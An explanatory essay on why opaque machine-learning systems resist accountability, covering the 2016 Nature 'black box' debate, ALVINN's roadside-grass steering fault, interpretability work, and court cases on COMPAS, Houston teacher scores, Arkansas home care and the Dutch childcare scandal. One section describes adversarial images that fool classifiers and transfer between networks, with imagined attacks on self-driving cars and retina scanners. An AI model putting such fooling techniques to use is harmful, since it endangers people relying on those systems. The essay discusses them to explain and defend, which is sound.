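# Why opaque machine-learning systems are hard to hold to account, and the 2016 "black box" debate in Nature

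## The 2016 debate in Nature and the ideas behind it

In machine learning, a computer derives the rules for a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The resulting model is a function, fitted to data, that turns inputs such as a patient's record into outputs such as a risk score. Lenders use these models to decide on loans, physicians to guide diagnoses, employers to choose whom to hire, and judges in parts of the United States to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. For many of these models, nobody, including the engineers who built them, can follow how a particular input led to a particular output. This makes it hard for scientists to know whether to believe a model's results, and for people denied a loan or a job because of a model to find out why, which leaves them little basis for objecting.

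The science journal Nature published three pieces on the problem in the autumn of 2016. An editorial of 22 September, *Algorithm and blues*, complained that algorithms had spread through public life without the usual safeguards. In a news feature of 5 October, which Scientific American reprinted as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, the staff reporter Davide Castelvecchi asked whether scientists can trust machines they do not understand. In a comment article of 13 October, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and the law scholar Ryan Calo said researchers should study how AI systems were already affecting the people subject to them.

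Castelvecchi's feature is mostly about one family of models, neural networks, and the worry makes little sense without some idea of how they work.

### How a neural network learns and stores what it learned

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Castelvecchi began with one small enough to describe in full. Dean Pomerleau, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built it to steer a vehicle using camera images and named it ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. As Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), the software shrank each video frame to a grid of 30 by 32 pixels and gave every pixel its own input unit, 960 in all. Each input unit was connected to all five units in a middle, or "hidden", layer, and each hidden unit was connected to all 30 output units.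 The output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

Each connection has a strength, or weight, which is just a number. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve that keeps the result within bounds. For one hidden unit the sum is

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀ + b)

where the x's are the pixel brightnesses, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset and f is the curve. The output units do the same sum on the five hidden values. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so is the steering.

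Training consists of changing the weights. While a person drove, the computer ran each frame through the network and compared the 30 outputs with the outputs that would have matched the person's steering. The target was a smooth hill of activity around the right direction. If that direction lay midway between two output units, those two should stand at 0.98, their outer neighbours at 0.80, the next at 0.54, and so on down. An algorithm called back-propagation then works from the outputs back towards the inputs and calculates, for every weight, how fast the total error E would change if that weight grew slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

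new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Pomerleau's software did this about 50 times over a changing stock of 200 road scenes, which took roughly five minutes of driving at 4 miles an hour. A good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to get back to it. The software therefore also made 14 sideways-shifted copies of each frame and corrected the steering to match.

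No one specifies what a road looks like at any point in this procedure. The weights move to wherever the error is low, and because each example shifts many of them a little, no single weight has to mean anything by itself. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, list 3,994 weights for a later version of the network with four hidden units (961 × 4 into the hidden layer and 5 × 30 out of it, where 961 and 5 each include one constant offset). The steering depended on all of them together. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compared this to the way the brain stores a phone number when he spoke to Castelvecchi. The digits are probably stored in a bunch of synapses, but no definite sequence of bits spells out the number.

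By 2016 engineers were building networks with millions of weights. In 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had entered a computer-vision contest with a "deep" network, one with many layers. It sorted photographs from a collection of 1.2 million far better than any other method. Deep learning then spread quickly through industry and science. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming, told Castelvecchi that people understand the networks they make no better than they understand a human brain.

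A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot see or cannot understand how it turns one into the other. Berjon explains this engineering term in a blog post on AI. A system is opaque to a person who cannot understand it, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or the model's complexity. An explanation is an account of why a system gave the output it did, in terms its recipient can follow. Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

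A system can be opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. An August 2016 article in the magazine Nautilus pointed out that because neural networks are computer programs, an engineer can find out everything they do and still understand very little about how or why they do it.

### Decisions without appeal

The Nature editorial *Algorithm and blues* focused on how profiling affects ordinary citizens. It described an industry that combines large data sets, such as records of people's internet habits, into profiles of individuals. Advertisers use these profiles, which also inform decisions on credit, insurance, hiring and firing, and can lead a security agency to treat somebody as a threat. The editors objected that profiling lacked the protections surrounding other uses of power in a democracy, including oversight, due process, a way to appeal, and rules under which old offences eventually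 drop off a person's record. Most people could not find out what their profile was based on, or even that they had one.

The editors' most concrete example is a hiring program that marks applicants down for a long commute. The data give the rule some support, since long commutes correlate with high staff turnover. But poorer people, often from minorities, tend to live further from business districts, so the rule shuts out applicants who already struggle to find work, and it may deepen unemployment where they live. The editors feared that predictions based on crime data would cause similar spirals. They also cited the risk scores that some American courts use in probation and parole decisions, which critics alleged were biased against black people and the supplier denied.

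As a first step, the editors asked the designers of algorithms to disclose where their training data come from. They wanted people to have the right to see their own data, learn how a company had derived their profile, and challenge it. They were more cautious about disclosing the algorithms themselves. Disclosure would allow scrutiny, but companies would resist it to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming the system. So the editors looked to research on audits, in which outsiders would test an algorithm for bias while keeping it secret.

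Little of this depends on neural networks. Anyone can understand a commute penalty once they know about it, and the applicant's problem is that the employer does not disclose it. The editors did mention systems whose designers have little idea how they reach a conclusion, but mainly as a subject for further research. The proposals would help less with such systems than they appear to. A list of data sources would not tell a rejected applicant that her commute had counted against her, and a right to learn how a profile was produced is of little use if the company does not know either.

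### Whether to trust what nobody understands

Castelvecchi began with systems that puzzle their own designers, and his first example was a failure of ALVINN. In 1991 Pomerleau was in the test vehicle, a Humvee in this account, when it swerved as it approached a bridge. He grabbed the wheel in time. He later tested the software in the laboratory on many different images and found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to steer, and that the bridge's appearance had disrupted this. Years later David Gunning, who managed the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scientific American that this method was the "observer approach". The investigator treats the system as a black box, experiments on it and infers its behaviour from the results.

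Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gives a fuller account. He trained a network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway, where the upper left corner of the picture always contained a dark triangle of grass. The larger the triangle, the further left the vehicle had strayed and the more it needed to turn right. Because the grass was such a good guide, training put large weights on the pixels in the corners and largely neglected the middle and bottom of the picture. The network then drove for about four miles. At the bridge, a concrete barrier took the place of the grass, and the safety driver had to take over. In a test on 180 pictures, the average steering error more than doubled for the 32 that showed a guardrail.

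The training aimed for a low average error, and steering by grass achieves that on a road with few bridges. Pomerleau saw that a longer training drive would not have fixed the fault, because relying on the grass would still reduce error on ordinary stretches by more than it added at the rare bridge. He first added random speckle to the training pictures, but this made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible. He then had the software add or alter shapes roughly the size of cars and guardrails, mostly near the edges, in three out of every four presentations of a picture. This made the edges an unreliable guide for steering. The retrained network drove 21.2 miles of the same highway, including the bridge, before a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

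So the network had driven well for several miles for a bad reason that its performance did not reveal, and Pomerleau could fix the fault because he had found that reason. His thesis also qualifies Castelvecchi's remark that such networks are as opaque as the brain. One of its central claims is that neural networks are "not just black boxes", and Pomerleau supported it with diagrams of the weights that clearly show the heavy reliance on the corners. But these networks had only a handful of hidden units, and even then he could not explain some of the weights. He conceded that the diagrams gave only a rough explanation of what a unit was doing.

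The sociologist Bruno Latour held that science and technology become more opaque the more they succeed. *The Black Box of AI* (Karastergiou, 2021), a master's thesis on how Nature and Scientific American covered the subject, applied this to deep learning. It argued that nobody feels a need to ask how a system works while it seems to work, and that people look inside only after it fails. The grass and bridge examples fit that description well.

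Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, gave Castelvecchi a case that is harder because the machine works. Suppose engineers train a deep network on old mammograms, each labelled with whether the woman later developed breast cancer. The network might learn to respond to signs in the tissue that no radiologist knows about, and flag a woman who appears healthy. If its predictions were very accurate, she might have to consider a preventive mastectomy without knowing what her risk factor was. That choice is already difficult for women who carry a known risk gene.

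The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a patient needs more than accuracy. Without knowing the reason for the result, her doctors could not tell her whether a milder treatment would remove the danger. They also could not check whether the result was based on her tissue or on how one clinic took its pictures, which would be the same kind of mistake as relying on the roadside grass.

The physicists and biologists in the feature were concerned about a different loss, that of understanding. Vincenzo Innocente, who pioneered the use of AI at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, said he was not satisfied with a machine that tells cats from dogs, because a scientist wants to be able to state the difference. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist and programmer at Google, said that the knowledge ends up in the network rather than in us. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, doubted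 that explanation would always be possible. He compared the problem to meeting aliens whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour and trying to grasp how the world looks to them.

### Looking inside, and fooling the network

Several groups tried anyway. Vedaldi's took networks that had already learned to classify pictures and ran the training algorithms more or less in reverse. Training normally adjusts a network's weights until it gives the right answer for a fixed picture. Vedaldi's group kept the weights fixed and had the algorithm look for a picture that would produce a given response inside the network. The details that survive in the reconstructed picture indicate which features the network represents. For the imaginary cancer detector, this would be a way to investigate which part of the mammogram had triggered the warning.

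In 2015 Tyka and colleagues at Google extended the idea with a program called Deep Dream. It changes an ordinary photograph step by step to strengthen the response of one chosen unit in the top layer. If that unit responds to birds, birds begin to appear in faces and buildings. Google let anyone download the program, and within days the pictures had spread across the internet. The pictures show what a unit responds to, but at best they only hint at why the network gave a particular answer to a particular picture.

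In the feature's most worrying result, from 2014, Clune's team used a related technique to produce images that look to a person like random noise or abstract patterns but that a network classifies as familiar things. It classified wiggly lines as a starfish and black and yellow stripes as a school bus. Evidently the network needed only the stripes, not wheels or windows, much as ALVINN had needed grass more than road. The same images also worked on networks trained on different data sets, so the fault was not limited to one training run, and an attacker might prepare an image on his own network and use it against somebody else's. Clune imagined hackers steering a self-driving car into a billboard that its network mistook for road, or getting past a White House retina scanner as Barack Obama, but he reported no such attack.

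When Castelvecchi wrote, nobody had a general solution. Research on the problem then grew into a large field, mostly under the name "adversarial examples", which covers both ordinary pictures with small, deliberate changes and Clune's abstract patterns. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add manipulated pictures, correctly labelled, to the training set. This makes networks harder to fool but not immune. Many other defences looked strong when they were published, but better attacks later defeated them, and there was still no general solution in the early 2020s.

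### Models that state their reasons

Some of the researchers in the feature concluded that deep learning should have competitors. Lipson and Michael Schmidt, then both at Cornell University, had presented one in 2009, an algorithm called Eureqa. It starts with random combinations of mathematical building blocks such as plus, minus, sine and cosine. It varies them by trial and error, in a process modelled on Darwinian evolution, until it finds the formulae that best describe the data, and then proposes experiments to test them. Given measurements of swinging pendulums, it rediscovered laws of Newtonian mechanics. The result is an equation that a physicist can read. Lipson said that Eureqa models usually have about a dozen parameters.

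Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, had published the Automatic Statistician in 2015, a program that looks for trends and anomalies in a data set and writes a report that explains its reasoning in detail. Ghahramani thought such transparency was essential in science and useful well beyond it. He pointed out that banks in many countries are legally required to tell customers why they refused them a loan, and that a deep-learning algorithm might not be able to supply the reason. Ellie Dobson, director of data science at the firm Arundo Analytics, said that if a decision on British interest rates went wrong, the Bank of England could hardly say that "the black box made me do it".

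Other computer scientists answered that transparent methods can complement deep learning but cannot replace it. They said these methods work well when a problem already comes as a set of abstract facts, but less well at perception, which requires extracting facts from raw data. This fairly explains Eureqa's success, since a pendulum's position is a meaningful number before any algorithm processes it, while a single pixel of a mammogram is not. But the feature does not discuss how applications for credit or jobs, and the records behind a sentencing score, reach the computer largely as abstract facts, such as income, commuting time and previous convictions. Nature's editors had worried about these decisions two weeks earlier, and the difficulty of perception does little to justify using opaque systems to make them.

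Two of Castelvecchi's interviewees thought that demanding reasons was asking too much. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique in Paris, said that there are things people cannot put into words. A doctor will give some reasons for a diagnosis, he said, but it takes 20 years to make a good doctor because the knowledge is not all in books. The researchers on this side of the argument added that phenomena such as the weather or the stock market may have no short, simple description. Baldi said more bluntly that scientists rely on their own brains all day without knowing how they work, so they should not fuss about a black box in the laboratory.

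Mallat's example is less one-sided than he suggested, because his doctor does give reasons, and a colleague can dispute them even though they are incomplete. Ghahramani and Dobson were asking for roughly this, reasons that somebody can state and defend, and neither demanded a full account of the mechanism. A central bank likewise explains its decisions without describing the brain activity of its committee.

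### Studying systems already in use

Crawford and Calo wrote in the week the White House published its report on the future of AI. They had helped to organise the four workshops behind the report, and they thought the discussions had revealed a blind spot. Hospitals, courts, employers and lenders were already using AI, but there was no agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. In some settings the harm fell disproportionately on groups already at a disadvantage. Their evidence included a finding by the newsroom ProPublica that a score used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. They thought fears of a future superintelligence were distracting researchers from these problems.

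They found three usual responses to the social effects of AI and judged them insufficient even in combination. They called one "deploy and comply": a company releases a system, follows the law and industry practice, and fixes whatever draws criticism. Google adjusted its image-recognition software in 2015 after it labelled a black couple as gorillas. Facebook made an exception to its rule on nude images of children after people protested its removal of the famous photograph of Kim Phúc fleeing napalm in Vietnam. Both companies acted after bad publicity, which a person refused a loan usually can't count on.

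In the approach known as values in design, developers identify the people a system will affect and build those people's values into it, for instance with the help of focus groups. Crawford and Calo wanted more of this, but noted that it tends to start from the assumption that the system will be built. It is less useful for deciding that a court or a hospital should not have one. The thought experiments they had in mind were the machine that comes to rule humanity and the trolley problem, in which a person must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it threatens one worker instead of five. Applied to self-driving cars, the trolley problem offers little guidance on how safe a car should be before it goes on the road, or on whether the money would do more good in public transport.

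Crawford and Calo instead proposed "social-systems analysis", which considers all the possible effects of a system on all parties, at every stage from conception to regulation. It draws on law, sociology and anthropology as well as computer science. Their main example is from Chicago, where algorithm-generated "heat maps" identified people thought likely to be involved in a shooting. A study published the month before their article had indicated that the maps made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. An analyst would look into the history of the police data, ask residents about it, and ask whether the police used similar techniques to predict misconduct by their own officers. Crawford and Calo applied the same approach to one other case, a pneumonia model that gave wrong results for patients with asthma because of how the hospital routinely treated them.

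Researchers reached the Chicago finding by comparing what happened to people, so they did not need to examine how the model worked. The result would stand even if the algorithm had been a simple points score. The approach is therefore attractive for systems that are hard to inspect, and it also captures things that inspection would miss, such as what officers do with a name once they have it.

Crawford and Calo also observed that some people already get explanations and others do not. Wealthy investors have a right to understand the financial decisions made on their behalf, while low-income loan applicants are often left wondering why they were refused. Financial advisers had been slow to adopt machine learning because their clients expected them to account for every decision. This is only one contrast, but it suggests that opacity is partly a matter of bargaining power, with firms choosing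 methods they can explain when customers can insist on reasons.

In their proposal, Crawford and Calo named the disciplines to involve and asked governments, foundations and companies for funding, but they did not say who would have to act on an analysis that found harm. Studying effects on a whole community also does not by itself give any one member a way to contest a decision.

### Trust and remedy

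The three pieces raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a result should be believed, and whether a person harmed by a decision can do anything about it. Innocente, Tyka and Clune were concerned with the first question, while the editors and, for the most part, Crawford and Calo were concerned with the second. Ghahramani's refused loan and Dobson's central bank also belong with the second, although they appear in a feature about trust.

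Whether to believe a model depends on how it performs over many cases, and evidence of that may not help a person challenge a single decision. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95 of every 100 applicants. The lender has a decent reason to rely on it, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan can't use that figure to prove the mistake, and the lender is more likely to quote it against her. She might still have a remedy, even if nobody understands the model, if the lender lets her appeal to a loan officer who decides the case afresh. She might also understand that her commute counted against her but have nobody to complain to.

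An explanation can help with both questions. The physicist wants it to learn about the world and to catch errors like the roadside grass. The applicant wants grounds to argue, so she needs the reasons in her own case, which a general description of the model may not supply.

Baldi's remark about the brain concerns belief. People trust experts whose thinking they cannot inspect, but they can also question those experts, overrule them and take them to court. Berjon replied to a later version of the argument, objecting that it treats trust as depending only on opacity.

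In November 2016, soon after the feature appeared, a historical linguist used the blog post *Artificial intelligence* (2016) to draw two lessons from it for historical linguistics, which had begun to use the same methods: the algorithms give answers without insight, and people who learn what triggers those answers can easily trick them.

Nature returned to the subject several times. In 2020 it published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, in which Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues criticized a paper by Scott McKinney and colleagues on an AI system for breast-cancer screening, a use close to the one Vedaldi had imagined. McKinney co-wrote the response, Liu, Shetty and colleagues' *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). They were debating the kind of transparency that lets other scientists repeat the work, which depends more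 on what researchers publish than on how complicated their network is. In March 2022 the journal ran a news article by Savage, *Breaking into the black box of artificial intelligence*, whose title echoes Castelvecchi's.

A later Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, took up Crawford and Calo's complaint about distraction and added a political argument. The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They said it also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

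## How opacity gets in the way of accountability

Someone who is refused a loan because of a model's output needs a person or body that will hear her complaint and can act on it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or a company, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. His definition was narrower than the common use of the word, which he thought had become a loose term for good government.

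The actor is held to account in stages. It first has to tell the forum what it did, and give reasons if something went wrong. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the conduct itself. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the consequences can range from a fine or damages to a resignation or bad publicity. Bovens insisted that consequences must be possible, even if the forum doesn't punish anyone, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency is not enough either, since a lender could publish every line of its software without anyone having to read it or the lender having to answer questions about it.

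The actor in the loan example is the lender, or perhaps the firm that built the model, but not the model itself. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people who ask why a bank turned them down want a justification, not only a cause. On this view, the people who use the software must be able to justify the decisions they base on it, but the software itself does not have to.

### Why the forum does not know

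Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical training, and a mismatch between large machine-learning models and human reasoning, which can leave even a specialist with full access unable to understand a model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, added a fourth, unwitting opacity. The people who commission, design and run a system often do not think to write down what they did, so nobody can later find out who chose the training data, what the buyer meant the score to be used for, or what managers told staff to do with it. Cobbe and her co-authors, computer scientists and lawyers at Cambridge, drew on English administrative law, in which a judge reviews the whole process behind a decision, from the steps that precede it to its effects.

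These sources interrupt the exchange between actor and forum at different points, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Source of opacity | Where it interrupts the exchange | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The actor has the information and withholds it | Disclosure, to the public or in confidence to a court or auditor |
| Lack of technical training | The forum has the information but cannot frame good questions | Expert witnesses, technical staff, accounts in plain language |
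| Mismatch between large models and human reasoning | The actor has no reasons to give, and experts cannot supply them | A simpler model, or evidence from testing how the model behaves |
| Missing records | The forum cannot establish who decided what, so it cannot judge them | Record-keeping from the start |

A system can also be opaque for several reasons at once. A court may force a company to hand over its model and then discover that nobody can interpret it. An organization can even use disclosure to hide information, by burying the relevant page among thousands of others or by writing for readers other than those who need it. Some researchers have proposed teaching the public how models work. Cobbe and colleagues object that this puts the burden on the people subject to the decisions, who often have no choice about accepting them and care more about the purpose of the process and its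 effects on them.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge and whether anyone could obtain it. In shallow opacity, a person affected by a bank's decision does not know how the bank reached it, but the bank could find out and tell her. This is a matter of power, and it can arise with any software. In standard opacity, the usual "black box", even experts who have studied a trained network cannot explain what it does. In deep opacity, nobody could know, however carefully they worked. His example is a large data set that its owner believes to be anonymous. An analyst can establish what today's methods reveal about the people in it, but not what future methods or combination with other data will reveal.

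Deep opacity causes problems mainly before a decision is made. A hospital, for example, cannot honestly promise patients that nobody will ever identify them, and their consent is less informed than it seems. Deep opacity matters less once a bank has refused a loan, because the applicant is asking about one calculation on one set of data. The important distinction for her is between shallow and standard opacity, which is often harder to draw in actual disputes than Müller's definitions suggest.

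### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe had designed this tool to help prison and probation staff decide on supervision and treatment. It compares information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview with data on other offenders, then gives separate scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently.

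Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a secret method. His appeal led to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

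Northpointe treated the weights of the factors and the way it combined them as a trade secret, and withheld them from Loomis, the judge who sentenced him and the justices who heard his appeal. Loomis saw his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers. He could have pointed out a mistake in the entry giving 12 earlier arrests, for example, but he could not learn how much those arrests had counted. An expert witness for the defence, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

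Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the tool scored men and women the same way, then compared each person with others of the same sex. Because the calculation was secret, neither side could prove its version. The court decided that the dispute did not matter, because a tool that ignores gender will misjudge both men and women. It approved the use of gender, though none of the justices had seen the calculation.

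In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence without a dissent, but it limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with COMPAS scores must carry written cautions, including that Northpointe keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had completed a study of whether they worked for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies, most recently ProPublica's, had suggested they might rate minority offenders too high. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

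The cautions are a weak remedy for secrecy. A judge who reads them learns that important facts are missing and that a score may be wrong, but cannot work out how far to discount it because the size of the error is unknown. The sentence survived because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same terms without seeing the scores, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin could examine his other reasons in the transcript. That makes the judge accountable for the sentence without anyone having to account for the score. But nobody can test his statement about what he would have done, and at the hearing he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community.

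Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without comment, over her objection. She did not expect the company to be neutral, but she thought the court could have taken its interest into account when reading the brief.

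### Houston's teachers and the score nobody could check

In Houston the employer was in the dark as well. From the 2011–12 school year the city's school district rated its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each had contributed to students' progress in standardized tests. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. The opinion in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) explains the general method. The software compared the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

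index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from the average, and an index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. A teacher at −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although an expert for the teachers testified that there was no meaningful difference between them.

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged school principals partly by whether they met it. The district said it dismissed nobody on the scores alone, but the court found documents that suggested otherwise, including letters that gave the scores as a reason for termination.

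SAS kept its source code and equations from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to, and that teachers could not recalculate their own. The teachers' expert could not do so either, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could. If a teacher did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It said a correction would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, reasoned that if one wrong score could alter all the rest, a teacher could verify her own only by seeing the data behind everyone's.

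This case does not fit neatly into Müller's scheme. The opacity was shallow in that SAS could presumably have explained its own calculation, but the institution that used the scores against people could not explain it. Buying a system from a vendor can leave the deployer, the organisation that makes the decisions, unable to explain them to the forum.

The teachers' best precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who were dismissed over traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals in 1982 because the laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the men could not have them retested. Judge Smith thought the teachers had a stronger case in one respect, because chemists broadly agree on how to detect cocaine, while educational researchers were still arguing about how to measure good teaching. In May 2017 he ruled that their claim of unfair procedure could go to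 trial.

The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The teachers' own expert had conceded that a score correlates with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use imprecise measures. The judge was therefore willing to assume that the scores had some value, but he still held that a teacher must have a way to contest hers.

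Judge Smith also responded to secrecy differently from the Wisconsin court. His court, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, did not ask SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency cannot give fair procedure while it relies on a secret algorithm, the court should strike down the agency's policy and leave the secret alone. A forum can therefore pass judgement even when the first step fails, by treating the missing account as a reason to rule against the actor. The two rulings did not openly conflict, because the Wisconsin court had forbidden judges to let the score decide the matter, while in Houston the score came close to deciding it.

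The parties settled the case before trial in October 2017. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district would pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop dismissing teachers based on "unverifiable" scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the promise lasts as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score, so the district could in principle return to value-added ratings with a more open supplier. Judge Smith did not find that any particular teacher's score was wrong, and the teachers' complaint was that they had no means of showing it.

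### Cuts to home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people at home get out of bed, wash and eat. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, and state officials thought this invited favouritism. In January 2016 the state switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal agency that oversees the Medicaid health programme had approved the state's new home-care scheme on the understanding that an objective tool would set the hours. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but software now ran about 60 of the answers through a kind of flow chart to assign the person to a category, which determined the number of hours.

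Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not changed. Seven people sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's case summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts for them.

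At first, recipients did not know an algorithm was involved. The nurses could not explain the results and blamed the computer. But the method was no great secret. It came from InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers, and fits on about 20 pages. A lay reader would struggle with them, but an expert can work through them by hand. During a hearing in a separate federal lawsuit, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas asked InterRAI's president, Brant Fries, to work through the calculation for Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the state had been using the wrong calculation for her.

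The software's supplier had installed a version that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries later reported that this had worked against about 19 per cent of recipients, though he did not call it an error, since New York used the same version. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few. The state's own appeals had not revealed any of this. At one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. An appeal is of little use if neither the patient nor the official who hears it knows how the software calculated the hours.

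In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm, which by then covered about 8,000 people. He ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The department could not simply go back to the nurses, because a federal official wrote to the state that Medicaid would not approve a method that relied on professional discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. After the department brought the algorithm back through an emergency rule, Griffen held the department in contempt of court. The state supreme court overturned that order in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have got round Griffen's order by "running to the legislature", as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

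The recipients won in court because of how the state had adopted the rule. The mistakes in the software emerged almost by accident, because a lawyer was able to ask the designer in person to work through one case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare allowance. During the 2010s it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them for suspected fraud, and demanded repayments that ruined some families. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents did not know that they had a score. Officials did not know why the model had picked an application, so they could not tell a suspicious application from one that only resembled suspicious ones.

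The model selected parents for checks, but most of the harm came from rules that people had written. If parents could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Many other parents came under suspicion without any model, because officials were investigating their childminding agency. When parents asked for their files, some received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out, and judges had to decide appeals without documents that would have helped the parents.

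Journalists and a few members of parliament eventually got enough of the documents to ask effective questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and held ministers, officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts responsible. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority for its discriminatory use of nationality. These consequences were heavier than any in the American cases, but they came years after many of the families had lost their savings.

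### How much complexity had to do with it

Complexity was not the main obstacle in any of these disputes. Northpointe and SAS refused to reveal calculations that specialists could at least have tried to follow. Arkansas had a readable method, but its software implemented that method incorrectly. The Dutch parents needed their own files and a milder rule more than they needed an explanation of the risk model. Ordinary measures, such as a disclosure order, a check of the software against worked examples or a complete case file, would have exposed each problem earlier.

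Making a system simpler does not by itself make it fair. After 2018 Arkansas adopted a different assessment that was technically less complex but still used algorithms. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had fought the earlier cuts, says that the new assessment found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their help before they could appeal. The advocates are not neutral, but they object to the lack of a hearing, which a clearer formula would not have provided.

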